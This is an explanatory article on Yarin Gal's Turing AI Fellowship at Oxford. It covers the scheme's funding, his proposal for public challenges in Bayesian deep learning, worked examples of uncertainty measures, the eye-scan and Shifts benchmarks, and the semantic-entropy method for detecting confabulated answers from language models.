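# Yarin Gal's Turing AI Fellowship at Oxford

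## What is the fellowship, how much was it worth and what was it meant to do?

Yarin Gal is a computer scientist who leads the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML) at the University of Oxford. In October 2019 he became one of the first five Turing AI Fellows, whom the UK government pays to work on artificial intelligence at British universities. His project was on Bayesian deep learning, a family of methods that estimate how uncertain a neural network's predictions are. Gal planned to set public challenges with shared data and scoring, and to turn the entries into free software for industry.

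The award ran for five years, from 1 October 2019 to 30 September 2024, according to the University of Oxford's *Democratising Safe and Robust AI through Public Challenges in Bayesian Deep Learning*. It began about three weeks before ministers announced it.

Gal took his doctorate at Cambridge under Zoubin Ghahramani, a leading figure in probabilistic machine learning, and held a research fellowship there before moving to Oxford, according to UCSP's speaker biography, *Yarin Gal*. It also lists him as director of research at the government's AI Safety Institute, a post he took up during the Turing fellowship. In 2019 he was known for his work on uncertainty in neural networks. The University of Oxford's profile, *Yarin Gal*, credits him with substantial contributions to early work in modern Bayesian deep learning and with tools used in medicine, robotics and astronomy, and at NASA.

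### The scheme and its money

The fellowships followed a 2017 government review of the British AI industry led by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti. In the 2018 Budget, the Treasury promised up to £50 million "to bring the best global researchers in AI to the UK", according to Computer Weekly's *Chancellor Philip Hammond's 2018 Budget dishes out £1.6bn for 'advanced' tech*. The scheme was worth £46 million at launch.

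Three bodies were involved in the first round, though accounts of the award often name only one. Gal's funding statement for a 2024 paper in *Nature*, which Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?* reproduces, describes their roles most clearly. The Office for AI, a government unit, provided the money through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most British research funding. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, delivered the fellowship, which included running the competition.

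The institute opened that competition in February 2019 and closed it to new applicants on 29 March, according to the University of Southampton's *Turing Senior AI Fellowships and Turing AI Fellowships Call* (2019). Newcastle University's *Turing AI Fellowships* (2019), a briefing note for staff, set an internal deadline of 17 March and allowed at most three applicants from the university. Each applicant needed a letter from a head of school or dean. Those who passed the outline stage had until 9 June to submit a full proposal.

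The scheme offered between three and five fellowships at two levels. Senior fellowships went to people who already led their field at the rank of full professor, and ordinary ones to "established mid-career researchers with recognised leadership potential". Gal won a mid-career fellowship. He already worked at Oxford, so the scheme kept a researcher in Britain rather than bringing one in from abroad.

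The government named the five winners on 24 October 2019 in *Government backs next generation of scientists to transform healthcare*, a release mostly about new doctoral places. Neil Lawrence at Cambridge, the only senior fellow, would study the design of whole machine-learning systems, from collecting data to making decisions. Tim Dodwell at Exeter would combine simulation with physical experiments to test aircraft designs. Maria Liakata at Warwick would use people's online language to look for changes in their mental health, and Anna Scaife at Manchester would build methods for radio telescopes that produce more data than anyone can store. Gal's project was the only one with the stated subject of safety and robustness in deep learning generally, with no single field of application.

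In the notes to that release, the government put the first wave's funding at £8.5 million and offered another £37.5 million for later rounds, which together make up the £46 million. The first wave's funding averages £1.7 million for each of the five fellows, but Gal's award may have been larger or smaller. Lawrence's senior post allowed a higher salary than the others, and the call permitted part-time fellowships. In a later round of the same scheme, awards ranged from £2.6 million to £4.4 million.

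Neither the government nor Oxford gave a figure for Gal's fellowship alone when they announced the award, and Oxford's project page does not give one either. According to Newcastle's note, a fellowship at Gal's level would contribute at most £75,000 a year towards salary, plus on-costs such as the employer's pension payments. The limit for senior fellows was £110,000. Over five years, the contribution to Gal's salary could therefore have reached £375,000 before on-costs. The limit applied only to pay, so the fellowship's total value cannot be calculated from it.

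His grant reference, EP/V030302/1, does not establish the amount either, because other fellows cite it too. Liakata's fellowship appears under that number in the acknowledgements of *Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text* (2022), a paper on mood changes in posts to a peer-support network. Scaife cites it in *Fanaroff-Riley classification of radio galaxies using group-equivariant convolutional neural networks* (2021). At least three of the five fellows therefore share the reference, most likely because UKRI made a single grant for the cohort. Searching for papers by grant number will therefore return work that Gal had no part in. Scaife's papers are the easiest to mistake for his, because the government's list of fellows, *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*, also includes Bayesian deep learning among her research areas. A paper can be attributed to Gal's fellowship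 only if its funding statement links the number to him.

### The later rounds

UKRI awarded the remaining £37.5 million through its engineering and physical sciences council, for two other kinds of fellowship. Their names closely resemble Gal's title, and several of the holders are his colleagues at Oxford.

UKRI announced fifteen Turing AI Acceleration Fellows on 27 November 2020, with £20 million from the government. Like Gal, they were mid-career researchers, and their awards also ran for five years. Several had proposed work heavy in mathematics, so a separate programme for the mathematical sciences added £2.3 million, which raises the mean funding per fellow from £1.33 million to about £1.49 million.

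The World-Leading Researcher Fellowships were larger and went to more senior people. The first five fellows, announced in October 2021, shared £18 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Global leaders named as Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellows*. They included Ghahramani, Gal's former supervisor. The government provided another £20 million for two more competitions, which produced two fellows in October 2023 and three in October 2024. The 2024 fellows shared £15 million, according to UKRI's *World-leading researchers named as Turing AI fellows*.

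| Round | Announced | Fellows | Government funding | Mean per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cohort, including Gal | October 2019 | 5 | £8.5 million | £1.7 million |
| Acceleration | November 2020 | 15 | £20 million | £1.33 million |
| World-Leading Researcher | October 2021 | 5 | £18 million | £3.6 million |
| World-Leading Researcher | October 2024 | 3 | £15 million | £5 million |

The University of Oxford's *Turing AI Fellowships* gives exact sums for two of Gal's Oxford colleagues: £3,063,356 for Philip Torr, who works on making neural networks harder to fool, and £3,625,312 for Michael Wooldridge, who simulates markets and other systems as crowds of software agents. Both held World-Leading Researcher awards, each worth about twice the first cohort's mean. The university added £400,000 per fellow from central and divisional funds, and their departments also provided support. UKRI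 expected that kind of contribution because it wanted each of these fellows to found a centre of excellence, whereas Gal's award was for one research programme.

Two later schemes also use the Turing name but are separate from the £46 million scheme. UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships* (2025) offered £22 million in awards of between £500,000 and £2,187,500. The University of Cambridge's *EPSRC Turing AI Global Fellowships* describes up to five awards of £4.5 million for researchers based abroad.

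### The proposal

Gal started from the problem that AI researchers and practitioners each lacked expertise the other had. Methods for estimating a network's uncertainty existed by 2019, and some companies and hospitals used them. Oxford's project page describes their use in medicine as "identifying when an AI system is guessing at random". But practitioners needed expert knowledge of AI to build these methods into products, and the researchers who invented them needed expert knowledge of the applications to see where they fell short. For example, an eye clinic may know that a new camera changes the look of its scans but have nobody who can build a network that copes with the change, while a machine-learning group with such a network may never hear about the camera.

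The public challenges were meant to connect the two. Gal's group would turn a real use of AI in industry into a task that anyone could attempt, scored specifically on safety and robustness. The choice of score matters a good deal. Suppose two networks each read 100 scans, and a doctor checks the 20 on which each network's confidence is lowest. Network A gets 90 of the 100 right, but its confidence scores are no better than chance at picking out its mistakes, so about 8 of its 10 mistakes are among the 80 scans that no doctor sees. Network B gets only 88 right, but 10 of its 12 mistakes are among the 20 scans the doctor checks, which leaves 2. On the unchecked scans, A is right about 90% of the time and B 97.5%, so a clinic would do better with B even though A would rank first on overall accuracy.

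Competitors would then submit models, which would accumulate in an open-source toolbox. Practitioners without the training to build a method themselves could take one from the toolbox, knowing how well it had done on a task like their own. Researchers would use the same tasks in their papers, comparing each new method with those in the toolbox and then adding it. Oxford's page describes the hoped-for result as "a self-sustained ecosystem". Academics would keep contributing because they need benchmarks to publish against, and industry would keep using what they contributed. Gal used "democratising" in the title to mean reducing the expertise people need to use these methods.

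The plan is sensible, and academics had a real incentive to take part, since much of machine learning was already organised around shared benchmarks by 2019. The industrial side is less certain. Companies had to release data good enough to make a realistic task, and practitioners had to adopt research code that somebody would need to maintain after the funding ended. A model that scores well on one hospital's images also may not score well on another's. Oxford's summary of the project gives no target for the number of challenges, entrants or industrial users, so it is hard to judge whether the industrial half of the plan succeeded.

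"Safe" had a fairly narrow meaning here. The proposal was about systems that make predictions and the danger that they would give confident wrong answers, especially on data unlike their training data. It did not address AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

### How a network can report its doubt

A neural network that classifies images already produces numbers that look like a measure of its confidence. Its last layer computes a score for each possible answer, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. People read these numbers as probabilities, but they add up to 1 whatever the input. A network trained to sort eye scans into "diseased" and "healthy" will divide its probability between those two answers even for a photograph of a bicycle.

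The probabilities can also rise for unfamiliar inputs, when they should fall. With two classes, the softmax reduces to 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where *s* is the difference between the two scores. A difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, a difference of 4 gives 0.98 and a difference of 8 gives 0.9997. If an unusual scan has some feature at several times its normal strength, the difference in scores may grow in proportion, giving a probability close to 1 for a kind of image that was not in the training data. The formula does not account for how far the input is from the training data.

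A better measure has to separate two sources of doubt. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, as when a scan is blurred or the disease is at a stage where competent doctors disagree. More training scans of the same quality will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as when the training set held few or no patients like this one, and more data from similar patients would reduce it. The difference matters in practice because a clinic can retake a blurred scan, whereas a scan from an unfamiliar camera needs a human reader now and new training examples later.

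Ordinary training gives no direct handle on epistemic uncertainty, since it ends with one setting of the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Many other settings would have fitted the training data about as well. They would agree with one another on familiar inputs, where the data pinned them down, and could differ widely elsewhere. Bayesian deep learning keeps track of these alternatives. It begins with a prior distribution over the weights *w* and uses the training data *D* to update it to a posterior distribution, p(w | D), which gives more weight to settings that explain the data well. To predict an answer *y* for a new input *x*, it averages over all of them:

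p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead draw a few plausible settings of the weights from an approximation to the posterior, run the input through the network with each setting, and average the results.

Gal's best-known contribution was a way to get those samples with relatively little computation. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016), Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on. Each run on the same scan then uses a different random selection of units and gives a slightly different answer. They showed that training with dropout can be understood as fitting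 an approximate posterior over the weights, which makes the repeated runs approximate samples from it. Engineers could apply this to a network already trained with dropout, without retraining it, but each prediction then took a few dozen runs instead of one.

What remains is to turn the spread of answers into a number. The usual tool is entropy, which is low when probability sits on one answer and high when it is spread over many. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p* of "yes" it is

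H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

in units called nats. It is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, 0.693, when *p* is 0.5.

Suppose three sampled networks estimate the chance of disease from one eye scan as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5, and its entropy, called the predictive entropy, measures the total uncertainty. Here it is 0.693 nats, the highest possible. The networks' individual entropies are 0.325, 0.693 and 0.325. Their average, 0.448, estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when we know which network to trust. Subtracting this average from the total leaves 0.245 nats, which comes entirely from disagreement between the networks and estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

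| Chances from the three networks | Mean | Predictive entropy | Average single entropy | Difference (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.245 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same mean and predictive entropy, so anyone who saw only the averaged prediction could not tell them apart. Collecting more data of the same kind might help in the first row, but probably not in the second, where all the networks agree that the scan is a toss-up.

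The method can fail in cases like the third row, where three networks agree on 0.9 and so register no epistemic uncertainty. They may all be wrong, for instance because they learned the same misleading cue from the same training set. The measure depends on variety among the samples, and researchers disputed whether dropout supplies the right kind. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that with a fixed dropout rate the spread need not shrink as data accumulates, although epistemic uncertainty is by definition the kind that shrinks with more data. Tuning the rate to the data partly answers that objection. A rival approach compares several complete networks trained from different random starting points, which takes several times as much computation as training one. Theory does not establish which approximation will best pick out the misread scans in a clinic, so the candidates have to be tested on the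 same realistic data and scored the same way.

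## Which public benchmarks and competitions came out of it?

During the fellowship, Gal and his group helped produce a benchmark for reading eye scans, a competition at a major conference and a large dataset drawn from the services of Yandex, a Russian technology company. All three fit his proposal closely. None is certain to have come out of the fellowship, though one almost certainly did.

A work counts as a credited output only if its funding statement names the fellowship. A matching subject and date are much weaker evidence, because Gal's group had other sponsors for very similar work.

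One of those sponsors was Intel. On 1 September 2018, thirteen months before the fellowship began, the group started a project with Intel Labs to build benchmarks from real applications of Bayesian deep learning. The plan in the University of Oxford's *Real World Benchmarks for Deep Probabilistic AI* also included a public competition at a conference workshop. Gal later proposed nearly the same plan for the fellowship. Oxford lists the Intel project's end date as December 2029, which may be a mistake for 2019, so it is hard to tell how long the project and the fellowship overlapped.

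### Sending uncertain eye scans to a doctor

OATML's first benchmark, *Bayesian Deep Learning Benchmarks* (2019), grew out of the Intel period. The group created the code repository on 1 June 2019, four months before the fellowship started. The repository includes image files named "intel" and "turing", which are probably sponsors' logos. The accompanying paper has no funding statement, so the benchmark is not credited to the fellowship, although the fellowship may have paid for some of the later work.

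The task is to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) used 35,126 training photographs that specialists had graded from 0 (no disease) to 4. A network had to decide whether each photograph showed moderate or worse disease, and about 19% did.

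For each test scan, the network gives a diagnosis and a predictive entropy. The scoring program refers the scans with the highest entropy to a hypothetical doctor and measures accuracy on the rest. Accuracy rises with referral only if misdiagnosed scans tend to have higher entropy. To test the networks under distribution shift, Filos and colleagues then ran the same trained networks on photographs from India, taken of a different group of patients with different cameras.

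They compared five ways of estimating uncertainty, with random referral as a control:

- a standard network, which counts as confident when its output is close to 0 or 1
- mean-field variational inference, which learns an average and a spread for each weight separately
- a deep ensemble of separately trained standard networks
- Monte Carlo dropout, Gal's own method, with 100 runs per scan
- an ensemble of dropout networks

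| Accuracy (%) | Original data, no referral | Original data, half referred | Indian data, no referral | Indian data, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random referral | 84.2 | 84.8 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Standard network | 84.2 | 86.1 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| Mean-field inference | 84.3 | 88.1 | 77.2 | 81.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| Dropout | 84.5 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3 | 92.4 | 79.4 | 87.1 |

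With no referral, the methods were almost equally accurate, so the gaps after referral come mainly from differences in the quality of their uncertainty estimates. On the Indian scans, the standard network gained only one point from referring half its cases, while the ensemble of dropout networks gained almost eight. None of the networks was strong at diagnosis; a program that labelled every case "healthy" would have scored about 81% on the original test set.

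Researchers had mostly tested new methods on the UCI datasets, small tables with 4 to 16 input columns. An earlier comparison on those datasets had placed mean-field inference well above dropout, but dropout did better on the eye scans. Filos and colleagues concluded that researchers had tuned their methods to the small tables. Gal's group had an interest in that result, since dropout was his method and the group had designed the test and tuned every competing method.

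The group's follow-up was less favourable to dropout. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) describes a benchmark first presented in 2021 and used networks about ten times as large. It tested six methods, each alone and as an ensemble of three, because earlier papers had often compared ensembles with single networks.

In one test, networks trained without any severe cases were shown only severe ones. Most methods still performed adequately. The dropout network made no mistakes on the remaining scans once about half had been referred to a doctor, while the standard network needed a referral rate nearly 20 percentage points higher to do the same.

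The other test repeated the move from American to Indian scans. For this test, Band and colleagues also reported AUROC, the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen diseased scan higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| AUROC on Indian scans | No referral | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.922 | 0.801 | 0.554 |
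| Dropout | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.653 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.674 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.930 |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 0.932 | 0.949 | 0.942 |

Without referral, the networks scored higher on Indian scans than on American ones. The standard network's AUROC was 0.922 on the Indian scans and 0.874 on the American ones, and nearly every method met the National Health Service's minimum standard for automated screening, so a hospital that checked only those figures could have approved them. But when the networks chose which scans to refer to a doctor, the AUROC of most methods fell on the scans they kept. Referral did remove some mistakes, as dropout's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.2% when the doctor took 70% of the Indian scans. On American scans, the same procedure raised it from 90.9% to 98.1%.

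The two studies' results also conflict. Both trained networks on the same source of scans and tested them on the same Indian collection, but referral raised dropout's AUROC from 0.740 to 0.799 in 2019 and lowered it in the follow-up. The networks and the image processing had changed in between. This complicates Gal's plan, in which a clinic would pick whichever method had done best on a task like its own, because the best method may depend on details of the network as much as on the task.

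Band and colleagues thank Google Research and Intel Labs for computing resources. The two lead authors also acknowledge the Rhodes Trust, and Rudner acknowledges the chip company Qualcomm and the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. The acknowledgements do not mention the fellowship, so this benchmark is not credited to it either.

### The competition against a costly reference

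A competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 directly tested whether a method computes what it is meant to, an average over the posterior distribution of the weights. The eye-scan task instead measures whether an uncertainty estimate is useful. Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University led the competition's organisers, who included Gal.

The organisers needed something close to the true answer, so they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an algorithm that moves through the possible settings of the weights and collects samples. Given unlimited time, its samples match the true posterior. It is far too slow for normal use, so the organisers spread the work over hundreds of TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues had developed the approach earlier that year in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021).

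Entrants could use any cheaper method, and their score depended on how closely its predictions matched the reference. For image tasks there were two measures. Agreement is the share of images on which the entry and the reference choose the same answer. Total variation distance compares all the probabilities:

TV = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

where *p* is the entry's probability for answer *y* and *q* is the reference's. Suppose the reference gives three possible answers 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an entry gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They agree on the top answer, and the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.1.

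Teams made hundreds of submissions. The $3,000 first prize went to Thomas Möllenhoff, Emtiyaz Khan and three colleagues, according to the organisers' website, *NeurIPS BDL competition* (2021). On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, their entry chose the same answer as the reference on 78.7% of images and had a distance of 0.198. The next two entries reached 77.8% and 77.3% agreement, according to results reprinted in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024).

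All the winning methods were multi-modal, meaning they covered several of the separate regions, called modes, where good settings of a network's weights tend to lie. A simple approximation describes only the region around one solution. Among the winners, Möllenhoff's team combined multiple runs of a variational method. Arnaud Delaunoy, who won $500, trained the members of an ensemble one after another, starting each from the previous one to save computation.

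The competition suited researchers better than it suited the practitioners in Gal's proposal. It scored entries on how closely they matched the reference, so an entry that diagnosed patients better than the reference did would have lost marks for differing from it. Izmailov and colleagues had also found that the reference method generalises surprisingly badly under distribution shift, the situation that most concerned Gal. The organisers had planned to decide the smaller of the two tracks on retinopathy scans, but they switched to CIFAR-10 for the final evaluation.

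Neither the competition's website nor the abstract of the organisers' paper, *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), mentions the fellowship. The competition therefore can't be counted as a credited output, although it fits the fellowship's plan and dates.

### Shifts: data from a working company

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) came closest to the industrial challenge Gal had described. Yandex led the work and supplied most of the data from its own services, and three of the sixteen authors were at Oxford. *Shifts* set three tasks, each with a realistic difference between the training and test data.

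In the weather task, models predict the temperature or the type of precipitation, using 10 million rows of measurements and forecasts. They train on data from tropical, dry and mild climates, and the shifted test data comes from snowy and polar ones. In the translation task, models learn from formal English and Russian text and must then translate Reddit posts full of slang and spelling mistakes. The driving task has 600,000 ten-second scenes from Yandex's self-driving cars. Given the first five seconds, a model predicts where nearby vehicles will go in the next five. It trains on scenes from Moscow in dry weather, and the test includes scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, as well as rain and snow.

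Malinin and colleagues wanted one score for both error and uncertainty. They start with a model's average error on the whole test set, then replace its predictions with the correct answers, starting with the most uncertain, and plot how the average error falls. The score is the area under that curve, and lower is better.

Suppose a model makes three temperature forecasts that are wrong by 6, 3 and 0 degrees, an average error of 3. If it assigns the most uncertainty to the worst forecast and the least to the perfect one, the first correction lowers the average to 1, the second lowers it to 0, and the area is about 0.83. If the same forecasts have the reverse order of uncertainty, the first correction leaves the average at 3, the second lowers it only to 2, and the area is about 2.17. A model can therefore improve its score by making smaller errors or by assigning more uncertainty to the forecasts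 with larger errors.

Every baseline did worse on the shifted data. An ensemble's typical temperature error grew from 1.52 to 2.37 degrees, and its accuracy on precipitation fell from 68% to 47%. Translation quality dropped from 30.1 to 21.5 on the 0-to-100 BLEU scale. Ensembles beat single models clearly on weather and only slightly on translation. For temperature, using an ensemble reduced the area from 2.32 to 1.34.

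The driving results show why the joint score is useful. Malinin and colleagues compared two kinds of model, and the one with the lower prediction error had the worse area, 15.2 against 10.6, because its uncertainty estimates were a poorer guide to which predictions would be wrong. Both kinds were close to guessing at distinguishing familiar conditions from new ones, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.53.

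On the weather task, measures of epistemic uncertainty were much better than total uncertainty at recognising unfamiliar climates, with an AUROC of about 0.84 against 0.66. Total uncertainty was slightly better at finding errors, since noisy data cause mistakes in familiar climates too. A company would therefore need to decide whether it wanted to detect unfamiliar climates or errors before choosing a measure.

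Yandex ran a public challenge on the Shifts data, and *Shifts 2.0* (2022) extended the dataset. In the original paper, Malinin and colleagues thank "Intel and the Turing Institute" for funding OATML's part. Gal also lists the Alan Turing Institute as an affiliation. The institute delivered his fellowship, so the money probably came from that award. Shifts is the strongest candidate among the benchmarks for an output of the fellowship, but the acknowledgement does not name the award.

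### Do simple ensembles make Bayesian methods unnecessary?

Throughout these years, critics of Bayesian deep learning objected that an engineer could train the same network five times and average the answers without using the theory. These deep ensembles usually beat the methods that researchers called Bayesian, both in accuracy and in how well their stated confidence matched their results. Wilson recalls in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* that a common question at the field's annual workshop in 2019 was "Why not just have a workshop about deep ensembles?"

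The eye-scan results partly support the critics. Deep ensembles beat mean-field inference in 2019 and again on American scans in the follow-up, but they did not beat dropout on those American scans.

Wilson replies that ensembles are Bayesian in the most important sense. In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020), he argues that the Bayesian approach is distinguished by averaging over many settings of the weights instead of choosing one. An ensemble averages over a handful of settings, and because its members start from different places, they often end up in different modes. A method that explores one mode thoroughly may miss most of the important disagreement between settings.

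Izmailov and colleagues found evidence for this: the predictions of deep ensembles were closer to those of the compute-intensive reference than the predictions of standard variational inference were. The competition's organisers drew the same conclusion from the multi-modal winning entries.

I think a sceptic can accept all of that and still keep the practical point.

If averaging five networks counts as Bayesian, engineers can use Bayesian methods without learning the theory. The theory is useful only if it leads to methods that outperform a plain ensemble, which it sometimes does. With three networks each, Band and colleagues' ensemble of dropout networks reached an AUROC of 0.925 on American scans, against 0.903 for the plain ensemble. But on Indian scans with half referred, the plain ensemble did better, with 0.912 against 0.868.

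*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), a large comparison under distribution shift, found a clearer limit to ensembles. Ensembling improved most methods but failed when researchers fine-tuned large language models. A likely reason is that every member starts from the same pretrained weights, so the members end up much alike.

### What became of the toolbox

OATML no longer maintains its benchmark code, *bdl-benchmarks*, and a notice at the top of the repository directs visitors to Google's Uncertainty Baselines. OATML had planned further benchmarks on street scenes and galaxies but left them at the "pre-alpha" stage. The group had also invited outsiders to add their methods, but in a copy of the code, the main leaderboard holds only the five methods and the random control from the group's 2019 paper.

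Google's library took over the retinopathy task and became much larger. *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) describes 83 ready-made baselines covering 19 methods and 9 tasks. Six of the 26 authors, including Gal, belonged to OATML, and most of the others worked at Google. The paper describes earlier benchmarks, including the one from Oxford, as "unmaintained". It does not credit the fellowship. Gal's group contributed to a lasting toolbox, but Google led and hosted it, so the "self-sustained ecosystem" in the proposal came to depend on one company.

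A record of Google's *Uncertainty Baselines* (2020) shows that Google's programmers changed the library's code on 29 April 2025, near the end of the period for which good records exist, and that about 1,500 people had bookmarked it by then. Those figures do not show who the users were or how many people ran the benchmarks in 2025 and 2026.

The known users are researchers. Google lists 17 papers that used the code, and at least five of them introduced methods by the library's own authors. Other researchers took up the Oxford work separately, and *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification* (2022) cites both eye-scan benchmarks. Möllenhoff and his colleagues later developed their winning competition entry into a method for training much larger networks.

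There is much less evidence of industrial adoption. Yandex contributed data, and Google and Intel contributed computing, but this doesn't show that they used the results in products. Google Research's *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* presents the library as a tool for researchers and describes its use in research projects. As of April 2025, Google had made no official release of the library and warned that any part of its programming interface could change. A hospital or manufacturer using it would have had to maintain its own version, the kind of expert work Gal had hoped to spare them.

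## What other research did it help to fund?

Two papers in *Nature* credit the fellowship by name. One describes a way to catch some of the false answers that language models give, and the other describes a model that predicts which genetic mutations cause disease. Oxford's summary of Gal's 2019 proposal mentions neither subject. None of the papers behind the public benchmarks credits the fellowship by name.

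Language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and people call almost any false statement from one a hallucination. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) focused on one kind, which they call confabulation. A confabulated answer is wrong and arbitrary, so the model may give a different one if asked again. Their example is the cancer drug sotorasib, which acts on a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. When asked for the drug's target, a model sometimes named that protein and sometimes G12D, a different mutant.

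The funding statement links the fellowship only to Gal, the senior author, and not to the other three authors, who worked in his group. The University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* describes the study as partially funded by the Alan Turing Institute. The fellowship supported Gal while he worked on the paper, but it is unclear how much else it paid for.

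### Counting meanings instead of wordings

The networks in the eye-scan benchmarks chose between two diagnoses, so their predictive entropy was simple to compute. But a language model writes whole sentences and can word the same answer in several ways. Asked for the capital of France, it may assign all its probability to answers that mean Paris, but split it among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". Ordinary entropy is then high because it counts these as three different answers.

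Semantic entropy is computed over meanings instead, in three steps:

1. Put the same question to the model about ten times, with its random choice of words switched on, and keep all the answers.
2. Sort the answers into groups that share a meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that if either is true the other must be true as well.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy of the totals.

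Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. "The bridge opened in May 1931" entails "The bridge opened in 1931", but the second doesn't entail the first, so they go into different groups. The question counts as context, so "Paris" as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris", even though "Paris" makes no claim on its own.

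For a question *x*, with answers *s* sorted into groups *c*, the formulas are

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the answers in group c

SE(x) = − Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), summed over the groups

Suppose someone asks when a small bridge opened, and the model gives ten differently worded answers. Six give 1931, three give 1934 and one gives 1928. If the ten answers are equally probable, grouping them by year gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats. Counting every wording as distinct would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If all ten answers had been 1931, the semantic entropy would be 0, but counting every wording as distinct would still give 2.30 nats.

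In practice some answers are more probable than others. A language model generates tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This makes long answers look improbable. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35 and twenty give 0.12, although every token was equally probable. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which is equivalent to a probability of 0.9 in both cases, and rescale the group totals to add up to 1. They admit that the averaging has little theoretical justification. For models whose owners do not disclose token probabilities, they offer a "discrete" version that simply counts the answers in each group, as in the bridge example, and performed about as well.

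The method belongs to Gal's field but is not Bayesian in the way the eye-scan networks were, because all ten answers come from one model with the same weights and differ only through the random choice of words. It also does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The request "Name a river in France" has many correct answers, so it can produce high entropy even when all of the model's answers are correct.

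Lorenz Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar published an earlier version of the measure in 2023. For the *Nature* paper, the group changed how it estimated the entropy and fixed software bugs that had made the earlier results much worse, according to OATML's blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

### The 2024 experiments

For the main experiment, Farquhar and colleagues took 400 test questions from each of five collections, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary-school arithmetic problems. They tested six open models (three sizes of LLaMA 2, two of Falcon and one of Mistral) on every collection, which made 30 combinations of model and question set. Some of the questions came with reference passages, which the researchers withheld because the models made too few mistakes with them.

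Each model also gave one answer with almost no randomness, and GPT-4 marked it right or wrong against a reference answer. AUROC here measures how well the uncertainty scores separate wrong answers from right ones.

| Method | What it relies on | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| Asking the model | Its own verdict on whether its answer is true, after up to 20 solved examples | 0.698 |
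| Plain entropy | Sampled answers, not grouped | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | The model's internal state, plus examples of right and wrong answers | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size, so its advantage did not depend on one unusual model. These scores are moderate. At 0.79, the wrong answer has the lower entropy in about one in five pairs of right and wrong answers, so a user who trusted every low-entropy answer would still accept some wrong ones.

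The trained classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different collection than the test questions. Semantic entropy doesn't need examples of right and wrong answers, which makes it attractive when the questions change in this way. Its advantage over asking the model is less certain to last. Asking worked better with larger models, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become more competitive with very capable ones. The best models of 2026 are far stronger than any of the six in the experiment.

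In a second test, on longer text, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere. The researchers had GPT-4 break the biographies into 150 factual claims, which they checked by hand, finding 45 false. Resampling whole paragraphs would not have worked, because one version might describe a person's family and the next their career, and the entropy would reflect the choice of topic.

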